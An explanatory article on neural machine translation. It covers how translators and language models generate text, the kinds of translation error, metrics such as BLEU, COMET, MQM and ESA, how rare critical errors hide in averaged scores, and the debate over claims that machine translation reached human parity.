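# Rare errors in machine translation and the limits of scaling

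## How machine translators work and how their errors are counted

Machine translation software translates text from one human language into another. Since the mid-2010s, nearly all of it has relied on neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following rules written by linguists. The output now reads well enough that people use it for news, product pages, private messages and a good deal of official paperwork. Most of the remaining errors are harmless awkward phrasing, but a few change a number or drop a "not", and readers easily miss these because the surrounding sentences read smoothly. Developers have improved translators largely by scaling, which means training bigger networks on more data. The record of the past decade shows fairly well how scaling affects errors that were already rare, but understanding it requires some knowledge of how a translator produces text and how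 researchers score it.

### From probabilities to a translation

A neural translator works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Given a source text x and the part of the translation it has already produced, the network computes, for every token on the list, the probability that it comes next. If the source is the German *Der Hund schläft* and the output so far is "The dog", most of the probability might go to "is" and "sleeps", a little to "was", and next to none to "carburettor". The probability of a complete translation y is the product of these steps:

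p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Developers set these probabilities by training the network on existing human translations. They give it a source sentence with the first part of its translation and check the probability it assigned to the token the human translator wrote next. The penalty, known as cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability. It is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9, 0.69 for 0.5, and 4.6 for 0.01. The training program then adjusts the network slightly to lower the average penalty, and repeats this over millions of sentences. In the standard form of the loss, every token has equal weight in that average, so the "not" in a safety warning counts no more than a comma.

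The term neural machine translation (NMT) usually means a network of this kind, built only for translation and trained on source texts paired with their translations. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) trained two fairly typical NMT networks, one from German to English and one from English to German, using about 5.6 million sentence pairs and a list of 32,000 tokens.

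The system must use these probabilities to choose one translation. It can't check every possible output to find the most probable one, because with 32,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁰ possible outputs of twenty tokens. Most NMT systems therefore use beam search, an imperfect method that builds the output word by word while keeping a fixed number of the most probable partial translations. Another method is sampling, which draws each token at random according to its probability. A single sample tends to be worse than a beam search output, but a program can draw many and keep the best. In the version that Amrhein and Sennrich ran, known as minimum Bayes risk decoding, the network draws 100 samples, a scoring program compares each with all the others, and the sample with the highest average similarity is chosen. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes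 a related method, in which the system generates several candidates one after another and chooses among them by round-robin voting. Weaknesses in whatever scores the candidates can affect the choice in all such methods.

A large language model (LLM) computes next-token probabilities in the same way, and its initial training uses the same loss, but it learns from huge general collections of text that contain translations more or less by accident. It translates when a user gives it the source text and an instruction. In *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?*, Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues (2026) think this chance exposure to bilingual text is probably why LLMs can translate even historical languages rather well.

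In practice, the two kinds of system have converged. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports on the field's main public comparison, run annually by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). Most of that year's 28 participants used an LLM somewhere in their system, generally after further training. LLMs also accept instructions that a plain NMT network has no input for. For its 2026 comparison, WMT considered instructions about glossaries, formal or informal address, and file formats such as HTML, and announced that failure to follow such instructions would count as an error (WMT, 2026).

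### Kinds of error

Researchers sort translation errors in many ways, but seven kinds cover most of the errors discussed below. Several of the examples come from *SALTED* (Raunak, Post and Menezes, 2022), which describes programs that flag particular errors in the output of commercial translators, and from *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024).

| Error | Source | Translation |
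|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation: the wrong meaning | "chard", in a list of vegetables | German *Schmalz*, which means lard |
| Omission: missing content | A sentence contrasting an arrest on May 30 with the lack of arrests at a protest that day | German text that breaks off after "on the 30th" |
| Addition: content that the source lacks | "Take with water" | "Take with water after meals" |
| Hallucination: fluent or repetitive output with no basis in the source | "The Cougars are supposed to play No." | Two German headings, for web links and references |
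| Wrong number or unit | "6 feet apart" | "6 Meter", nearly twenty feet |
| Wrong reference of a pronoun | A remark by Confucius that another man might be a prince | "I might occupy the place of a prince" |
| Translationese: grammatical wording that follows the source too closely | German *Ich habe Hunger* | "I have hunger" |

The examples about the arrest and the six metres are real output from Google's translator in January 2021, and the stray headings are from Microsoft's. Quinjica and colleagues planted the pronoun error to test scoring programs. The lines about water and hunger are invented.

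A critical error can belong to almost any of these kinds. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a study of manuals for farm machinery, describes critical errors as deviations in meaning with health, safety, legal or financial consequences, and gives a removed negation and a wrong number as examples. So whether an error is critical depends on how the translation is used as well as on its words. Translating "six feet" as "six metres" does little damage in a story about a school corridor, but in the clearance instructions for a crane it might kill someone.

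### Four ways to score a translation

The oldest of the four methods in common use is BLEU, an automatic metric from 2002. Papineni (2002), in *Machine Translation Evaluation*, starts from the idea that a good machine translation resembles a professional human one, which the field calls a reference. BLEU measures what share of the output's single words, two-word, three-word and four-word sequences also occur in the reference, takes the geometric mean of the four shares, and multiplies it by a penalty if the output is shorter than the reference:

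BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here B is 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference. If the output is shorter, B is e^(1 − r/c), where c is the number of words in the output and r the number in the reference. The program gives no credit for repeating a matching word more times than it appears in the reference. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) explain in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation* that the program also pools the counts over the whole test set to give each system a single score.

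BLEU can score a translation that reverses the meaning above a correct one. Suppose the reference is "Do not take more than two tablets". The output "Do take more than two tablets" matches it on all six words, four of five pairs, three of four triples and two of three four-word sequences, and scores 0.67. "Take no more than two tablets" means the same as the reference but shares fewer sequences with it, and scores 0.45. BLEU was meant for whole test sets, where such errors in scoring partly cancel out, but its formula does not distinguish important words from unimportant ones.

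COMET replaces word matching with a trained model. In the main version described in *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020), a multilingual network turns the source, the output and the reference into vectors (lists of numbers). A second, smaller network takes the output and reference vectors, along with products and differences that also involve the source vector, and predicts the score a human would give. Training minimises the squared difference between predicted and human scores. A variant learns from pairs of translations of which humans rated one higher. On English–German pairs from WMT 2019, this variant agreed with the human preference about 71% of the time (converted from the correlation Rei and colleagues report), against 62% for BLEU. It still misjudges many individual sentences.

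Some of COMET's misjudgments are strange. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, gave it a file of empty lines as an English–German translation and got an average score of 0.335, compared with 0.837 for a commercial system. Fluent German sentences unrelated to the source got 0.373. Wrong numbers are a more practical concern. When Amrhein and Sennrich used a 2021 version of COMET to choose among their sampled translations, 16.6% of the numbers in the texts were wrong, compared with 4.6% when they used a simple metric based on overlapping letters and words. One translation chosen with COMET gave 1980 as the year a musician left his band, but the source had 1970.

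Newer metrics do better on some errors, but not all. Quinjica and colleagues built 1,031 pairs of English translations that differed by one planted error and checked whether each metric gave the faulty version a lower score. MetricX-24, a more recent trained metric, did best overall and, unlike COMET, reliably gave a lower score to translations with a wrong pronoun. No metric reliably detected a wrong tense or a "duke" changed to a "king". *Omnilingual MT* (2026) separately found that automatic metrics matched human judgments in most cases but handled register and paragraph coherence badly, and tended to give literal translations higher scores, which rewards translationese.

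Automatic metrics can also mislead when developers use them to build the systems being ranked. At WMT24, Unbabel-Tower70B ranked first in every language by automatic scores but did not keep that position in the human evaluation. The organisers thought this was probably because the system had selected its outputs using COMET, which they also used for the automatic ranking.

Human evaluation remains the standard for that reason, and its most detailed form is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). Freitag, Foster and colleagues designed a version at Google, described in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021). Professional translators score one segment at a time, usually a sentence or a paragraph, reading it in the context of its document. They mark up to five errors per segment and give each a category and a severity. A minor error adds 1 point and a major error adds 5, but a minor punctuation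 error adds only 0.1, and a segment too garbled to analyse gets 25. The segment's score is the sum of these points, averaged over annotators, and lower is better.

Freitag and colleagues chose a weight of 5 for major errors because it gave the best balance between a stable ranking of systems and the ability to tell them apart, not as an estimate of harm. The general MQM standard has a third level, critical, with recommended weights of 100 for critical errors, 10 for major and 1 for minor. Freitag and colleagues dropped the critical level, arguing that what is critical depends on the application and that annotators of general text would disagree about it. That reasoning is sound for ranking systems on news articles, but it means that a reversed dosage instruction counts as much as five awkward phrases.

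Error Span Annotation (ESA) is a cheaper method. The annotator marks each faulty stretch as minor or major, without naming the kind of error, and then gives the whole segment a score from 0 to 100. In the examples that Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues print, a translation with a missing speaker label got 86, and the one that rendered chard as lard and collards as cabbages got 17. Rankings use this overall score, partly because it avoids a problem with adding up penalties, where the total doubles if the same text appears twice, although the translation is no worse. However, the overall score depends on one person's impression of how much an error matters, and the published score does not record which kind of error lowered it.

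*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) has since revised the method so that annotators see several translations of the same document side by side, with a written description for each band of scores. With three translations on screen, annotators took 54 seconds per segment instead of 78 and agreed with each other somewhat better. WMT (2026) now judges automatic metrics by how well they predict these contrastive scores. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026) criticizes both MQM and ESA because two grades of severity are too coarse and a single score does not distinguish accurate wording from natural wording. Annotators also overlook errors, and changing the weights cannot correct for this.

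### Why an average says little about rare errors

All four methods give one score for a whole test set, which is an average or, with BLEU, close to one. Suppose two systems each translate 1,000 sentences, annotators score the translations by MQM, and every major error happens to be critical.

| | Minor errors | Major errors | Total points | Mean per sentence | Critical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
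| System A | 495 | 1 | 500 | 0.5 | 0.1% of sentences |
| System B | 400 | 20 | 500 | 0.5 | 2% of sentences |

System B makes twenty times as many dangerous errors as System A, but their mean scores are identical because System B's output is slightly more polished elsewhere. Counting major errors separately would reveal the difference in this case, but not in general, because "major" covers a harmless wrong noun as well as a lost negation.

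Part of the difficulty is that a developer could remove every rare major error and hardly see the mean score move. A major error in one sentence out of 1,000 adds 0.005 to the mean. In the data of Freitag and colleagues, the two best machine systems for Chinese to English were 0.10 apart, twenty times as much.

Test sets are also small. The English–German set in that study had 1,418 segments, and a system with a 0.1% rate of critical errors has about a 24% chance of making none on a set that size. To get around this, Raunak and colleagues ran their error detectors on German translations of 100,000 English sentences. The detectors flagged 318 errors in Google's output and 25 in Microsoft's. The true counts were probably higher, because the detectors were tuned to avoid false alarms even if that meant missing some errors. These are long-tail failures, meaning that each kind is rare but the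 many kinds together are not negligible.

A rate of 0.1% sounds reassuring, and for a single sentence it is. For a document of 500 sentences, if errors strike independently, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

or about 39%, and the expected number of errors is 0.5. At System B's rate of 2% an error somewhere in the document is practically certain.

However, it is doubtful that errors are independent. Freitag and colleagues found that machine translations from English to German came close to human quality on some documents and fell far short on others, and that all the systems had trouble with the same documents. It is natural to infer that critical errors cluster in the same way, but the scores don't show this directly because they cover errors of every severity.

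Suppose all the errors fall in one difficult document out of ten, where the rate is 1% per sentence. The overall rate is still 0.1% and the expected number per document is still 0.5. But the chance that a randomly chosen document contains an error drops from 39% to about 10%, while a difficult document has a better than 99% chance of containing one and contains five on average. Someone who translates a mixture of texts is then safer than if the errors were spread evenly, but an office that handles only difficult texts is much worse off. A second translation system may be little help as a check if it fails on the same documents.

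## Neural translation arrives and claims to match humans, 2014–2018

Before neural networks, the standard method was phrase-based statistical translation. A training program compared millions of sentences with their human translations, estimated which words corresponded to which, and stored matching words and short phrases in a table with their probabilities. To translate a sentence, the system split it into phrases from the table, looked up translations for each, and searched for a combination and order that scored well. Part of the score came from a separate statistical model of the target language, which favoured common sequences of words.

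The individual phrases were often right but fitted together badly. The system processed only a few neighbouring words at a time, so it put verbs in the wrong place and failed to make distant words agree. It copied any word missing from its table into the output untranslated. The results were often ugly, so readers could usually see that something had gone wrong.

### Encoders, attention and the Transformer

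The neural systems that appeared in 2014 replaced the phrase table and its companion models with a single network in two parts. An encoder turns the source sentence into vectors, and a decoder uses these to compute the probability of each next token of the translation. In the earliest versions, the encoder compressed the whole sentence into one fixed-length vector, and the systems translated long sentences poorly.

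Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio published a remedy the same year, known as attention. The encoder keeps one vector for every source token. Before each output token, the decoder gives every source vector x a score s for its relevance at that point, turns the scores into weights w that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average a. With M source tokens, the weight of token t and the average are

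wₜ = e^(sₜ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(s_M))

a = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_M x_M

When the system is about to write "dog" for *Der Hund schläft*, most of the weight might fall on *Hund*. The training data doesn't mark which words correspond, so the network learns the scoring along with the rest of the translation task.

These networks still read a sentence one token at a time, because each step depended on the one before. In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google removed this bottleneck with the Transformer, the design that today's LLMs use. In a Transformer, attention also connects the tokens of a sentence to one another, so the encoder can process them all at once. This made training much faster on the chips developers use, and made it practical to train larger networks on more text.

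### Google's neural system

Google started moving its public translator from phrase-based translation to neural networks in 2016. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) reported that the new system cut translation errors by an average of 60%. The system was a recurrent network, the older kind that processes text one token at a time, with attention and eight layers each in the encoder and decoder. It split rare words into pieces, and its beam search penalised candidate translations that left part of the source untranslated.

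For each of six language directions, Wu and colleagues drew 500 sentences at random from Wikipedia and news websites. People fluent in both languages saw the old system's translation, the new system's and a human one side by side, and rated each from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). The last column of the table is recalculated from the same ratings.

| Direction | Phrase-based | Neural | Human | Reported reduction in errors | Reduction measured against a perfect 6 |
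|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.885 | 5.428 | 5.504 | 87% | 49% |
| English to French | 4.932 | 5.295 | 5.496 | 64% | 34% |
| English to Chinese | 4.035 | 4.594 | 4.987 | 58% | 28% |
| Spanish to English | 4.872 | 5.187 | 5.372 | 63% | 28% |
| French to English | 5.046 | 5.343 | 5.404 | 83% | 31% |
| Chinese to English | 3.694 | 4.263 | 4.636 | 60% | 25% |

Nobody counted errors in this test. The reported reduction is the share of the gap between the phrase-based and the human rating that the neural system closed. For English to Spanish it is

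(5.428 − 4.885) / (5.504 − 4.885) ≈ 0.877

This treats the human translations as faultless, although the raters scored them only 4.6 to 5.5 out of 6. The system removed between a quarter and a half of the shortfall from a perfect score, which is still a large improvement for one change of method.

Wu and colleagues acknowledged that their test used fairly simple, isolated sentences and that raters did not always fully understand them out of context. They left longer or harder texts for later work. A sample of 500 sentences is also too small to reveal much about rare errors.

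### The six challenges

In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) looked for conditions in which neural translation failed. They compared phrase-based systems with neural systems that used attention but were not yet Transformers. Their BLEU scores are on the usual scale from 0 to 100.

Koehn and Knowles trained separate neural and phrase-based German–English systems on legal texts, medical texts, software documentation, the Koran and film subtitles, and tested each system on all five. The two methods did about equally well on the kind of text they were trained on, but the neural systems were nearly always worse on other kinds, sometimes much worse. For instance, the neural system trained on medical texts scored 3.9 BLEU on legal texts, while the phrase-based one scored 10.2.

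The phrase-based and neural systems also failed in different ways. For *Schaue um dich herum* ("Look around you"), the phrase-based medical system produced "Schaue by dich around". The neural system trained on the Koran produced "Take heed of your own souls", and the one trained on software produced "Switches to paused". A reader who knows no German can tell that the phrase-based output is broken, but has no reason to doubt the line about souls. Koehn and Knowles thought this was a particular concern for people who use machine translation to get the gist of a text.

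*Amount of training data.* For English to Spanish, they trained systems on between 0.4 million and 385.7 million words. With the smallest set, the neural system scored 1.6 and the phrase-based one 16.4. The neural system moved ahead at around 15 million words, and with all the data it led 31.1 to 28.4.

One test sentence in Koehn and Knowles's study was about a Republican strategy to counter the re-election of Obama. The neural system trained on the least data translated it as a fluent Spanish phrase about a coordinating body and self-determination. With eight times as much data, the system correctly called the strategy Republican but wrote of eliminating the re-election. When Koehn and Knowles doubled the data again, the system got the verb right but called the strategy Syrian. After one more doubling, the whole translation was correct. Average quality rose steadily with more data, but one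 of the intermediate systems introduced a new and quite believable error into this sentence.

Koehn and Knowles compared a neural and a phrase-based German–English system with the same BLEU score, 34.5, and found that the neural system translated rare words better, contrary to what researchers had expected. For words that never occurred in the training data, the neural system was right 60.1% of the time and the phrase-based system 53.2%. Many of these words are names, which a system can often copy, or German compounds, which it can translate in pieces. Both systems did worst on words that occurred exactly once in the training data, with the neural system right 52.2% of the time and the phrase-based system 48.6%.

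However, the neural system omitted more words, an estimated 3,769 of 64,379 compared with 2,274 for the phrase-based system. In one sentence about the police, the phrase-based system left the unknown verb *einkesselte* ("closed in on") in German, while the neural system wrote in fluent English that police "stabbed" the man.

The neural system was better on sentences of up to about 60 tokens and worse on longer ones. On sentences longer than 80 tokens, its output was only 86% as long as the human translation, so it was evidently leaving things out.

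If attention weights showed which source word each output word came from, a checker could use them to spot omissions. Koehn and Knowles compared the source word given the highest weight with the one picked by a conventional alignment program. The two matched between 72% and 78% of the time in five of six language directions, but only 15% of the time for German to English, where the weights were consistently off by one position. The translations were still good, and Koehn and Knowles could not explain the shift.

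In beam search, translation quality fell in nearly every case once the beam width, the number of partial translations kept, passed a certain point. That point ranged from 4 for Czech to English to about 30 for English to Romanian. Quality fell even though wider beams find outputs to which the network assigns a higher probability. The main problem was that translations became too short, for reasons that later work on search errors explained.

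Koehn and Knowles attributed most of this to neural systems behaving erratically when conditions differed much from those of training. This is dangerous because the decoder learns to write plausible sentences in the target language and continues to do so even when the source provides little usable information. Phrase-based systems, by contrast, tended to produce output that made their failures visible.

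Several of the challenges have since faded. In *Salute the Classic*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2024) repeated the tests with Meta's LLM Llama 2, which they trained further for German to English. Long sentences were no longer a problem, and the model coped with documents of up to 512 words. It also needed few translated examples. The version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) did best with just 10,000 sentence pairs and got worse with more. That result holds for languages with plenty of ordinary text, but they found that translation was still worse for low-resource languages. They also concluded that the problems with alignment and beam search may not apply to LLMs.

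Problems with domain mismatch and rare words were harder to fix. A model trained further on the Koran scored as much as 40 BLEU points lower on legal text than one trained on law. This is a harsh test, since few people would train a legal translation model that way, and a model trained on all five domains at once did consistently well. The result for rare words is more worrying. Llama 2 correctly translated 35% of words that appeared three or four times in the data, compared with 42% for an ordinary NMT network. It also omitted more of them (13.5% against 8.7%), although it was clearly better on common words. Llama 2 was small even by the standards of 2024, so these figures are a poor guide to the best systems of 2026, but they do show that a model can get better at the average sentence while getting worse at rare words.

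### Microsoft's claim of parity

In March 2018, Hassan, Aue and colleagues announced in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that a Microsoft research system had matched professional translators. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between people's scores for the machine's translations of a test set and their scores for human translations of the same set.

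The system combined the outputs of nine Transformer models. It was tested on sentences from the 2,001 news sentences that WMT had used for Chinese to English in 2017. Because WMT's own human translation contained errors, Microsoft ordered a new one from a commercial vendor. In each round, fifteen bilingual crowd workers saw one sentence at a time with one translation and rated from 0 to 100 how accurately it conveyed the meaning. Hassan and colleagues included deliberately damaged translations to catch inattentive workers.

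Microsoft's best system averaged 69.0, the new human translation 68.5, WMT's human translation 62.1 and Google's public translator 54.1. On three further samples of sentences, the new human translation scored 0.4, 2.1 and 1.4 points higher than Microsoft's system, but none of these differences was significant.

The evaluation was careful by the standards of the time, and Hassan and colleagues said plainly that parity did not mean freedom from error and might not extend to other languages or subjects. Its weak point is that it defined parity as the absence of a detectable difference between human and machine translations. A test can miss a real difference, especially when the ratings are noisy, so the claim depends on how sensitive the test was.

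Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, gave the same human and machine translations to professional translators and asked which conveyed the Chinese source better. On isolated sentences, the professionals chose the machine 50% of the time and the human 41%, a difference that was not significant. On whole news articles, which averaged about eight sentences, they chose the machine 37% of the time and the human 52%, a significant difference. When other professionals judged the English alone, they preferred the human version for both sentences and articles.

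Some errors in the articles were visible only when sentences were compared. One article was about an app for asking drivers to move their cars. The human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine translation used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". Each name is passable by itself, but Microsoft's system translated every sentence separately, so it could have kept the name consistent only by luck.

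Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, examined where the test sentences came from. About half had started out as English news that WMT had paid people to translate into Chinese, so the machine was in effect translating them back. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, and these sentences did have a less varied vocabulary. Toral and colleagues had five people rank the translations while seeing the neighbouring sentences. They ranked the human translation significantly higher for text originally in Chinese, and the machine slightly but not significantly higher for text originally in English. Microsoft's own ratings showed the same pattern. For text originally in Chinese, the crowd workers had scored the human translation about 5 points higher, a difference that was significant in one analysis and just missed significance in another (p =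 0.06).

The results also depended on the raters' expertise. Two of the five raters were professional translators and three were bilingual researchers in language technology. The professionals saw a clear gap between human and machine translation, while the researchers saw a smaller one that was not statistically significant. The professionals also agreed with each other more than the researchers did, though their agreement was still low (0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Two professionals are a very small sample, but crowd workers in an earlier study of eleven languages had shown the same leniency as the researchers.

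Toral and colleagues also found missing words and clumsy grammar in Microsoft's human translation, such as "Take a look of the astounding architecture". They suspected that the translator was inexperienced or had hastily post-edited machine output, which would mean that the machine had matched a rather weak human translation.

Members of both teams then collaborated on *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020). A bilingual co-author classified the errors in human and machine translations of 150 sentences without knowing which were which. At least one error appeared in 118 of the machine translations and 81 of the human ones. Errors in names appeared in 30 machine translations and 16 human ones, and errors in word order in 17 and 1.

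Hassan and colleagues had checked 500 sentences from the same system, using nearly the same categories, and found a wrong word in 7.6% of them. The 2020 count found a wrong word in 57% of its sentences. The samples differed, and the later annotator could see the surrounding document, but much of the discrepancy must come from how strict each annotator was, so an error rate is hard to interpret without knowing who counted the errors.

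The claim of parity holds only in a fairly narrow sense. Crowd workers scoring isolated sentences, half of which came from source text that was itself translated, could not reliably tell Microsoft's output from one vendor's work. Parity fails when professional translators judge articles originally written in Chinese, though the machine was not far behind. The professionals preferred its translation for more than a third of the articles. Läubli and colleagues also commissioned a second human translation, which its editors polished heavily for style, and raters did not find it significantly more accurate than the machine's. The editing had removed content from 62 of the 150 sentences, while the machine had left out content in 34.

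The criticism changed how the field tests its systems. From 2019, WMT used only texts originally written in the source language and let raters see the document. An English–Czech system that had beaten the human translation in 2018 was rated significantly worse than human translation under the new rules. Later comparisons with human translators have mostly had to meet these stricter conditions.

### Hofstadter's objection

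The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (2018) argued in *The Shallowness of Google Translate*, a January 2018 essay for *The Atlantic*, that programs like Google Translate process words without any grasp of what the words are about.

Douglas Hofstadter's French test described a couple who own two of everything, including "his car and her car, his towels and her towels", and a library each. French possessives agree with the thing owned, not the owner, so a literal translation loses the distinction between his and hers. Google produced *sa voiture et sa voiture, ses serviettes et ses serviettes*. A human translator would notice the problem and add something like *à lui* and *à elle*. *Douglas Hofstadter on the limitations of machine translation* (2018), a blog post that discusses the example, attributes the failure to a lack of common sense, a long-standing weakness of AI.

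*South Study Walking* (Hofstadter, 2018) reprints the Chinese test passage, which comes from a memoir by the playwright Yang Jiang. In it, a friend supposes that her husband is about to become a 南书房行走, which Google translated as "South study walking". The phrase baffled Hofstadter at first, but he searched the web, learned that it was a title for scholars who helped the Qing emperors draft their pronouncements, and translated it as "South Study special aide". Elsewhere in the passage, the husband, a university teacher, continues to supervise graduate students, which Google translated as "He is still a graduate student." Any reader would notice that "South study walking" is wrong, but the second error is short, grammatical and quite plausible.

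Hofstadter said that when he translated, he first formed images and ideas from the source and only then looked for words. He thought that fluent output tempts people to credit a program with understanding, as they did in the 1960s with ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist. He did not rule out machine understanding in principle, but he expected machines to translate novels and jokes well only once they were as full of ideas, emotions and experiences as people are, which he believed was extremely far away.

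Victor Mair, a scholar of Chinese, replied in Language Log's *Don't blame Google Translate* that nobody sensible expects a machine to equal a skilled translator, and that its proper use is to convey the gist. That is a fair defence of Google's product, but a reader who wants only the gist is the least likely to notice that the translation has turned a teacher into a graduate student. A doctoral student in the field objected in the comments that Hofstadter's explanations of particular errors were guesswork. The network considered whole sentences, so a wrong word did not prove that it had translated word by word.

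Hofstadter's argument has proved a poor forecast. Language models have since come much closer to professional translators without leading anything like a human life, and in a 2023 interview he said their progress had shaken his belief that such machines were a long way off. The Chinese example is also much less persuasive now, since a language model with a search engine can look up an obscure title just as he did.

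His diagnosis of the errors has held up better. From 2016 to 2023, the computer scientist Ernest Davis kept a list of easy sentences that translation programs get wrong. *Machine Translate fails on simple sentences* (Davis, 2023) includes a March 2023 test of a French sentence in which Henry sits down between Marie and the stage and blocks *sa vue*, her view of the stage. All five systems he could test on it wrote "his view", including ChatGPT and a Bing chatbot that presumably ran on GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Davis picks sentences because they cause trouble, so his list doesn't show how often the programs make errors, and the Bing chatbot did solve some puzzles that ChatGPT failed.

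One of Davis's variations shows that the systems were relying on gender stereotypes about jobs. In "The doctor and her sister shouted to Jacques, but they weren't loud enough", "they" refers to two women, so French needs the feminine *elles*. Google, Microsoft's translator and ChatGPT all wrote the masculine *ils*. When Davis changed the doctor to a secretary, all three correctly wrote *elles*.

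## Rare words, invented text and faulty search, 2017–2023

Koehn and Knowles showed in 2017 that neural translators had trouble with rare words, unfamiliar text and wide beam searches, but they could explain only part of what they found. Over the next six years, researchers studying dedicated NMT systems found causes in the training data, the network, and the method for picking one translation from the network's probabilities. Scaling up the training data can supply more examples of a rare word, but it cannot by itself fix a bad method of picking a translation.

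### Words with too few examples

A few words make up much of any large text, while most words rarely occur. According to Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. If "the", the most common English word, appears 60,000 times in a million words, the 10,000th most common word appears about six times, and a network has to learn its meaning, grammar and translation from those six occurrences.

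Raunak, Dalmia and colleagues (2020), in *On Long-Tailed Phenomena in Neural Machine Translation*, found that a small Transformer translating German to English was clearly worse at producing words that appeared only a few times in its training data. They also divided 7,200 German sentences into three equal groups by average token frequency. BLEU was 38.6 for the group with the most common tokens, 34.1 for the middle group and 33.0 for the group with the rarest. Sentences full of rare words may be difficult for other reasons too, so frequency may not explain the whole difference.

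Part of the explanation lies in how the network computes its probabilities. It represents the current context as a vector h and every token t as a vector vₜ, multiplies the two to get a score, and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(t) = e^(h·vₜ) / (the sum of e^(h·v) over all tokens)

The score depends on how closely the two vectors align and how long they are. Raunak and colleagues found that frequent tokens tended to have longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.43). Suppose two tokens fit the context equally well, but the common one scores 5 and the rare one 4 because its vector is shorter. The common token is then e¹, or about 2.7, times as probable as the rare one. Training also adjusts the vectors of rare tokens less often, which tends to leave them far from the vectors of common tokens with similar meanings.

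Their remedy was a different training penalty. They noticed that about 40% of the tokens in beam search's final choices had probabilities below 0.75, so the search evidently relies on tokens about which the network is unsure. If training punishes unsure predictions too heavily, they argued, the network becomes overconfident and leaves the search with fewer real alternatives. Their Anti-Focal loss for a token with probability p is

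−(1 + αp)^γ × log p

where α and γ are positive constants. Setting α to 0 would give the usual cross-entropy loss. With both constants at 1, the penalty for a probability of 0.6 is 4.08 times the penalty for 0.9, compared with 4.85 times under cross-entropy. The new loss is therefore slightly more lenient towards correct but unsure predictions.

The new loss raised BLEU for German to English from 32.15 to 33.17. Gains were 0.4 points for the most common tokens, 1.0 for the middle group and 0.8 for the rarest. The gap between the most common and the rarest group shrank only from 5.4 to 5.0 points, so the loss mostly improved translation in general. The datasets were small, with 237,000 sentence pairs for English and French, and it is unclear how much of the gain would carry over to a commercial system.

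Systems underuse rare words partly because of how they search for translations, as well as because they have few examples to learn from. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (Ott, Auli and colleagues, 2018) compared translations sampled from a network's probabilities with those produced by beam search. In the sampled translations, word frequencies closely matched those in human translations, except for extremely rare words. Beam search used common words too often and rare words too seldom.

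Suppose human translators render a French word as "car" 70% of the time and "automobile" 30% of the time, and the network has learned these proportions exactly. A system that always picks the more probable word will still write "car" every time. Ott and colleagues confirmed this effect by replacing each of ten words in the training data with one of two artificial alternatives, at a fixed rate. Samples from the network reproduced that rate, but beam search overproduced the more common alternative. More data can't correct this, because the network's probabilities are already right.

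More data did help networks learn the words themselves. In a network trained on 270,000 English–German sentence pairs, words in the rarest tenth of the text fell nearly 1.5 percentage points short of their proper share. The shortfall was only 0.4 points in an English–French network trained on about a hundred times as much data. But the median word in that tenth occurred 12 times in the smaller corpus and 2,552 times in the larger one, so the comparison is a poor guide to words that occurred only 12 times in the larger corpus.

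Enlarging a corpus makes every existing word more frequent, but it also adds new words that occur only once or twice. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, concluded that scaling leaves the overall shape of the distribution unchanged. On this view, more data shifts the difficulty to rarer words without ending it. Pang and colleagues found the same weakness in an LLM, Llama 2, which did worse than an ordinary NMT network on words that occurred three or four times in the data.

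### Sentence pairs that are not translations

Developers collect much of their training data from the web automatically, and some of the resulting sentence pairs are not translations. Ott and colleagues found that between 1.1% and 2.0% of the supposed translations in two standard training sets were largely copies of the source sentence.

These copies explain part of the trouble with wide beams. A network considers it unlikely that a translation will begin with a copied word, but after about three copied tokens it becomes almost certain that the copying will continue. For a sentence of 20 tokens, suppose the first token of a copy has a probability of 1% and each later one 99%, while every token of a good translation has 70%. Then the whole outputs have these probabilities:

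copy: 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 0.008

good translation: 0.7²⁰ ≈ 0.0008

The copy is ten times as probable. A narrow beam discards it at the first step, when other openings score much higher, but a wide beam keeps it long enough for it to be chosen. In the English–French system that Ott and colleagues tested, the share of copies in the output rose from 2.6% with a beam of 1 to 3.5% with a beam of 20. They also added copies to a clean training set and found that a rate of 1% could lower the BLEU score by 3.3 points with a beam of 20.

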